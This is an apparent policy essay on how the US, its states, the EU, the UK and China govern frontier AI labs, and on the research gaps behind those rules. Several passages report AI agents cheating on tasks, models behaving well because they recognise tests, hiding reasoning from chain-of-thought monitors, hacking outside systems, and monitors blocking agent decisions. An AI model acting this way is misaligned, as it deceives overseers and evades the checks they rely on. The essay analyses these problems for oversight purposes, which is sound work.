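The accord had no dates until members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the timetable.

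| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This sequence allows companies to hire their auditors a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. The wording is also weakest for the board committee, which is supposed to oversee the other three layers.

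Still, someone in government is now asking about progress, which makes the companies somewhat more answerable than they were when they signed the accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) states that the group must produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the start of February 2027. But Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the group's stated task is to coordinate the federal government's work so that the United States continues to lead in AI. Officials with that task have little reason to press a leading company to hold back a model.

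### Review before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought the federal government closer to checking models itself by setting up a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and help choose those partners.

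The government decides which models deserve attention, but the order contains no standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the AI executive order because he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead in AI, according to binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The draft would have asked for models up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products down, and the final order has 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). The opening section of the final order, The White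 House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits the country's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A later clause rules out using the order to create any mandatory licence or permit for AI models.

CAISI was already testing models under separate agreements. In the weeks before the order, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI can therefore test for more kinds of risk than the order's benchmark covers, but it has no permanent legal standing. Its access depends on the companies' consent, and its leadership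 depends on the White House, which pushed out one director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

Officials finished the detailed framework for the June order by the start of August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman mentioned it in an interview.

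On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential, but argues that Congress needs the framework to write good laws and that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

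Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying a leak reported by Axios, says that open-source models are exempt. If accurate, this is worrying. A check before release is most valuable for these models, because nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published.

Officials have gone well beyond the order. Within weeks of its signing, the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the government. The Foundation for American Innovation had predicted that the voluntary programme would become a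 licensing system, and it considered the prediction correct. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a real licensing system without a new law from Congress or an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke. Courts would quickly block an attempt to create one without either. But government pressure can work without a legal basis if a company would rather not fight, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had a great deal to lose.

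The White House has some ability to stop a model's release but has not accepted any obligation to do so. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes this as a shadow policy of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Companies can't tell in advance what would lead officials to intervene. If officials let a dangerous model through, they can say that stopping it was never their responsibility.

### State laws that bind a lab to its own plan

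American states have gone further than the federal government in imposing legal duties on labs. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

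The statute lists the topics that a framework must address, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights, its use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. But the developer decides what to write about each topic. For example, it must describe its approach to outside evaluation, but the statute does not require it to hire an evaluator. The developer also chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

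SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

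California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish the required documents, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The act does not let the state block a release. The penalties are small for these companies. Basu reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, which is 30,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation. A company would probably worry more about the publicity, or about what investigators might find in its emails.

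New York nearly went further. The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state its own standard to enforce, although a vague one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also holds labs to frameworks that they write themselves.

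These laws also require labs to report certain incidents, and ordinary law still applies. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking an older California statute against computer misuse.

The Trump administration sees such state laws as an obstacle. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly compliance regime (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Congress has also tried to override state rules on AI, so far without success. If it succeeded without passing a replacement, the labs' frameworks would become voluntary again, and the accord would be the main federal statement of what a lab owes the public.

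### The European Union

In the EU a lab also writes its own plan, but a regulator can overrule it. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have extra duties under the AI Act. They must evaluate these models, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be in this group.

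Companies can show that they are fulfilling these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security requires a company to write a framework and send it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The company must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks.

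But the company sets the risk tiers itself. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers by what a model can do, explains why it considers a given tier acceptable, and adds a safety margin. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by these criteria. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless a proper search finds nobody qualified or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

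Most of the leading American labs signed the Code. Meta refused, although it later signed Trump's accord, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses the Code must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the act, and show the Commission by some other means that it has done so.

Under the act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, included a delay to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but did not change this date. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

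The European Commission's powers are much stronger than California's. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies don't need approval before releasing a model, however, so the Commission would usually act after the model was already in use. The duties in the EU's AI Act are also tied to putting a model on the European market, so the act is poorly suited to a model that a lab uses only internally, to speed up its own research. California's law at least requires labs to explain how they manage the risk from internal use.

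### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's most experienced government testers, but it has no frontier AI law to enforce. It examines models before release by agreement with the labs. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by early 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. A lab that ignored the institute's findings would break no specific rule, and the institute could not delay the release.

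China's government controls releases much more tightly. Since August 2023, the Interim Measures for generative AI services have required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. A technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and sets out how companies must test for them, including with at least 2,000 questions. Regulators can order a company to correct or suspend its service.

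But the Chinese government uses these powers mainly to control content. Most of the 31 risks concern politically forbidden material, discrimination, infringement of commercial or personal rights, and unreliable answers. A separate, non-binding safety framework from 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Interim Measures also exempt AI that an organisation develops or uses without offering it to the public, so a lab can build a very capable model and use it in its own research without this review.

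China therefore shows that governments can set standards for AI and test models against them before release. It is weaker evidence that anyone knows how to do this for catastrophic risks, because writing 2,000 questions about forbidden topics is much easier than finding out whether a model would sabotage its developer.

| Plan | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What follows a breach |
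|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company | The company and an auditor it hires | The company | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Each company; the NSA's director decides only which models qualify for review | The government, if the company volunteers its model | Formally the company, though the White House has restricted two releases | No penalty for declining |
| California's SB 53 | Each large developer, in its framework | The developer, which must disclose any role for outsiders | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
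| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Each large developer, in its framework | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Each company, but the Commission can challenge its judgement | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the Commission if it chooses | The company; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
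| United Kingdom | Each company | The company, and the AI Security Institute by agreement | The company | No penalty specific to frontier AI |
| China's Interim Measures | The state, mainly for content | The company, following a state standard, with checks by regulators | Regulators, for services offered to the public | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws |

### Why governments rely on labs

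Governments leave some safety work to labs partly because labs know their models best. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters on the day of the accord, according to Duball. He is partly right, since a lab can watch a model throughout training, while an outside tester may get only a few weeks with the finished product.

Trump had just signed an agreement under which outsiders would assess every signatory's controls, and CAISI had completed dozens of assessments. Governments also know things that labs don't. The NSA understands foreign hackers better than a software company can, which is presumably why its director decides which models qualify for review.

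The government is also responsible for some of its own ignorance. The White House removed Burns from CAISI partly because he had worked at a lab. Eastland reports that officials also distrusted the most suitable outside evaluators because many had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. Worries about conflicts of interest and ideology are reasonable, but a government that excludes both former lab employees and people who have spent years studying the risks will have few experts left to hire.

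Labs that know about a risk may also be unwilling to act on it. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company with the best information failed to use it. Labs' superior knowledge is a good reason to make them disclose it, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, since the owners of a hacked server had no say in that decision.

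Speed is another reason. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made the recommendations in an earlier report by the House's AI task force obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive". A law that specified particular tests would become outdated, but legislators can leave the technical details to a regulator, as the EU has largely done. Government also sometimes acts quickly. The administration restricted two major models in the same month that Trump signed the June order, whereas the accord's signatories gave themselves three months after signing, until the end of December, to hire an auditor.

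Rivalry with China probably matters most to the White House. CBS News attributes the administration's approach to a prevailing belief that the United States must outpace China and dominate AI. Trump has said China "could not be happier" about opposition to new data centres in the United States. He blamed "negative forces" for the fears behind Amodei's call for a slower pace, and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax.

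The argument from rivalry with China is the same one labs make against slowing down alone, which is that a careless competitor would pull ahead. In both cases the answer is an agreement with the rival, but labs cannot negotiate one with China. The White House can, and it has taken steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, but a hotline is far from a shared limit on the pace of AI development.

Rivalry with China also justifies much less than the administration claims. A year's delay could be damaging if the race is close, but an outside audit or a published framework takes very little time, and a 30-day review takes little more. Chinese companies have competed hard while their government required assessments before launch. Stratfor warns that limits on the release and export of American models could hand foreign customers to Chinese rivals. That is a fair objection to improvised restrictions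 like those in June, but clear rules that companies could plan for would do less damage.

Interests may explain some of the policy better than these reasons do. Huang, who advises Trump on AI, runs the company that sells the chips, and AI investment has lifted the economy and the stock market. But in a Quinnipiac University poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails. Trump moved from dismissing the risks to endorsing independent audits weeks before an election, so the administration's position can change, though he went only as far as the companies were already willing to go.

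### What a law can do with a lab's own plan

Laws like SB 53 are a sensible answer to the argument about information. A state attorney general can enforce them without a theory of how to make AI safe, by checking whether a lab did what its framework says. These laws turn voluntary promises into duties, so a lab that committed to testing a model for hacking ability before release would break the law if it skipped the test to keep up with a rival. They also give some legal protection to employees who report a serious danger, and they require large developers to write a framework even if they would never have done so otherwise.

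Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and explain why it made the change within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. A lab could raise a threshold or drop a safeguard, explain that competitors had done the same, and still comply with the law.

A lab can also choose which promises become binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it withdrew a promise about training dangerous models, which was in the voluntary policy. A company may have a legitimate reason to keep the documents separate, such as wanting to set itself ambitious goals without facing a penalty every time it misses one. But readers can't assume that a court would enforce a lab's best-known commitments.

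Penalties for breaking a safety plan give a lab's lawyers a reason to make it vague. A precise commitment, such as running a test within a fixed number of days, is easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than a commitment to take "appropriate" measures. The most specific plans thus carry the greatest legal risk, although they are the most useful to outsiders.

Omissions from a lab's safety plan are even harder to address. California's list of topics and its definition of catastrophic risk prevent a lab from leaving out biological weapons altogether, and the EU's Code prevents it from leaving out any of the Code's four risks. But if a lab never mentions a risk outside those lists, an attorney general has no promise about it to enforce. A lab can also mention a risk but set the threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it for years.

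The EU has the best protection against labs omitting things from their frameworks or rewriting them, because the AI Act itself contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a lab weakens its framework, the Commission can argue that the new version no longer satisfies the law. This protection depends on whether the Commission has enough experts to recognise a bad threshold and is willing to order an American company to withdraw its main product during a trade dispute or an election.

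Even the Commission judges one model, or one company, at a time. Every lab could follow an adequate framework, and each new model could add only a little risk, while the industry as a whole still moved faster than anyone could build defences. No company would then have broken any of these governments' rules.

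## What both leave to research

A government that wanted to limit the pace of the whole industry would first have to measure it, and in early December 2026 senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic were still disagreeing in public about how to do that. Labs' frameworks and governments' rules also depend on research to provide tests that detect dangerous abilities, a measure of how much AI is speeding up its own development, evidence about a model's goals, and some agreement on what makes a safety argument convincing. Researchers have made progress on all four, but they often can't yet give a lab or regulator a dependable answer.

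### Tests of dangerous abilities

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers' safety frameworks name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and describe how test results will affect development and release. Anthropic's thresholds and the risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice follow this pattern. If a test misses an ability, the safeguards that depend on detecting it don't take effect.

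One difficulty is that tests become too easy as models improve. When researchers published MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and labs have since stopped reporting results, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93%. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can show that a model has passed a certain level, but not by how much.

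The same thing has happened to tests that a safety decision relied on. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company still rated the risk as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

A low score can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter the results too.

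Even an accurate test measures only what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who uses it and what defences they meet. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where US guidance is that failures preventing a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Labs mostly use capability thresholds instead of such figures. This makes it hard to judge whether a safeguard is strong enough, because nobody has stated how much risk it should remove.

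### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic declared in November that its threshold for automated research had been met. The threshold depends partly on how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. In February 2026 Anthropic relied on unpublished test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

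By August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe that AI had doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR then studied the question with much better access. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and examined the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

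The estimate used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

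Employees gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, where they estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. If half the time in a research project goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments to run, making the staff 12 times as fast would make the project only about 1.8 times as fast.

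METR's estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

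The result also depended on models that the public cannot see. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. A regulator without access to Anthropic's data would have struggled to settle that argument.

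Anthropic has suggested other measures that could make these changes easier to follow. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August and contributed to more than 90% of it. These percentages help track how much control people are handing over, but they do not measure how much faster the work is going.

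### Evidence about a model's goals

Anthropic recommends that developers that reach its threshold for automated research show that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves, but establishing what goals it has is much harder.

Gray Swan, a security startup, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan warns that even a low rate adds up because agents get many opportunities to cheat in a day's work. An agent with a 0.8% probability of cheating at each opportunity would have about a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities.

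Anthropic's larger models do better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that models' growing awareness of being tested makes such results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test, as OpenAI's Astra often did, may behave well only because it is being tested.

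Researchers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Kaplan acknowledged that stronger models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked to. He still expects monitors to help catch specific misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if developers improve the monitors along with the models. That would be valuable, but it would fall well short of the demonstration Anthropic recommends.

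Work on that larger demonstration is at an early stage. METR planned to begin work in 2026 on safety cases for alignment, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

### What counts as a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers in other industries have long used safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use similar arguments for some risks, and that the EU's Code requires companies to give their reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic would ideally like third parties to judge every frontier developer's argument. The White House Accord's auditors will also need some idea of what counts as good evidence.

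There is little agreement so far on how to build safety cases for frontier AI. The methods are at an early stage, and there is little guidance on how to turn test results into an argument that a system is safe. Ziosi and colleagues also consider it an open question whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all. Engineers developed them for mature systems with well-understood hazards. A safety case cannot rule out a danger nobody has thought of, and a long, careful document could make people feel safer than they should.

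METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report shows why a common standard would help. METR thought the evidence was inadequate, but there was no agreed standard for how much evidence was enough. A regulator asked to settle the disagreement would have to invent one while deciding.

### Who should solve 39 open problems

In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management, from setting objectives to reducing risk, and listed 39 open problems. For each problem, they named at least two groups as best placed to work on it. Developers appear in 37 of the entries, researchers of some kind in 31, and regulators or intergovernmental bodies in 16. Only one entry mentions funding as part of a group's role.

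These numbers reflect which types of organisation the list considers well placed to solve each problem. The list does not cover who has agreed to do the work, or whether a particular lab or university has already started. Many of the problems are also broad enough that several groups should work on them. For example, designing an outside assessment that protects a lab's secrets requires both the lab and the assessor. The list is presented as illustrative and was not intended to assign responsibility.

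The count does show that no problem on the list is the responsibility of one group alone. If one of the 39 problems is still unsolved in five years, each group listed beside it will be able to say that another was responsible.

The paper attributes only eight problems to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. It attributes another 18 to a poor fit between frontier AI and established ways of managing risk. In 12 cases, experts broadly agree on what to do, but organisations are not doing it well enough. For example, decisions about the internal use of models need to be more transparent, and outside assessors need to be independent of the labs they assess. Labs and governments can't fairly say they are waiting for scientists to solve these 12 problems.

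### A limit that depends on a measure

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on successive limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure of capability came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had explained it on 22 November in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

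Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers run the model on text they kept out of its training data. They take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, average these logarithms and reverse the sign. This gives the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which means it was as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

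Pachocki reported the loss of OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, OpenAI's model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37% to 47%, and the range where he expects new abilities corresponds to around 50%.

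Pachocki worries that once AI starts to improve pretraining itself, it could produce a rapid series of advances, as soon as 2027. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. He therefore wants labs to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

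Pachocki's proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. He also asked the industry to agree on the first limit instead of setting it himself.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit, most importantly that it measures only pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing well on practice tasks and can make it much more capable without changing the loss. OpenAI's older models illustrate the problem, according to figures IT之家 took from Kaplan's reply.

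| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan also warned that labs could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended.

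Losses are also hard to compare between labs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that labs use different data and different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokeniser that uses them can raise the loss per token of an equally good model. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would still need a common set of test texts and would have to keep those texts out of everyone's training data.

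Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors working inside labs. He also supports a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to develop its successor.

He is right that loss alone would make a poor limit, but Pachocki never proposed using it alone, and had already acknowledged that it doesn't reflect later training. Benchmarks do capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but they saturate. A limit that applied when a model crossed either a loss threshold or a benchmark threshold would be harder to evade than one based on either measure alone.

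Kaplan's reply also casts doubt on the threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家. If Anthropic's figure covers all the training that the law counts, most of its 2026 models fall below the threshold, although they are far more capable than the models legislators had in mind when they chose it.

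### What researchers need from others

METR's assessment was possible only because Anthropic invited it, and a lab that disliked its findings could decline to invite METR back. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, and provides technical help to the European AI Office.

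Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information. According to Infobae, it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement that Chan and Huamani reproduce, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

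That concern is reasonable, but it means the case for secrecy is strongest for the techniques that speed up AI research the most, so the most alarming findings will tend to be the hardest to check. A government body that could examine the evidence in confidence would reduce the problem. METR did have some freedom to criticise. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, it said publicly that the published one understated the acceleration.

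Embedded evaluators work inside a lab on a continuing basis, whereas METR's staff came for about 11 weeks to answer particular questions. Embedded evaluators can therefore watch a decision as the company makes it, and may notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. McCandlish described the scheme as separate from METR's assessment, but said the assessment showed why evaluators with more access can form a clearer picture. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluation. How much the public gains will depend on who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whom they can warn.

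Outside assessors often lack independence. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that many supposedly external audits were hybrids, in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication. Proposed remedies include pooled or public funding, having a regulator assign auditors in rotation from a list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. For most of these, assessors need governments to provide the money or change the law.

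Researchers also need someone to use their results. METR wrote in its 2025 progress report that its work would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. But a lab can ignore a better test of dangerous abilities, and unless a regulator requires the test, the researcher who developed it can do little except publish.

The field is small given how many plans depend on it. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. The numbers have probably grown since. In late 2026, Anthropic alone transferred more than 100 employees towards safety work, which is a large number by comparison.

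Outside funding is modest too. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research that July. Both are far smaller than the $30 billion or more that OpenAI was seeking from investors.

Labs spend more on safety than these grants suggest, but they publish few figures. According to Infobae, Anthropic calculated that safety work took up 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. One week at one company is a weak basis for generalising, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. If other labs regularly published the same figure, outsiders could at least see whether safety's share was rising or falling.

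### Giving the research to AI

If there are too few safety researchers, AI might do some of the work. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that could advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic staff told METR that AI was contributing to AI research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. METR studied AI research in general, so its findings do not show how well AI does safety research.

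Some safety work would be easier to hand over to AI agents than the rest. If a lab wants a model to flatter its users less and already has a reliable test for flattery, agents could try hundreds of remedies and keep the one that scores best. But if the lab asks them which of two research proposals to fund, it might take years to find out whether they chose the better one.

Much of the remaining safety problem is working out what to check. A lab that plans to automate alignment research still needs people to decide which failures matter and notice when a model has satisfied a measure without fixing the underlying problem. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but he doubts that work in these areas will keep pace with pretraining.

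Handing more research to AI also means supervising more AI. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, and its monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, according to Infobae. The agents made more than a billion decisions, so the monitors blocked over 20,000. Anthropic says that individual agents rarely misbehave, but warns that a single decision could have larger consequences as it automates more of the work. The figure covers only what the monitors caught, so it doesn't show how much they missed.

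### Research as a shared task

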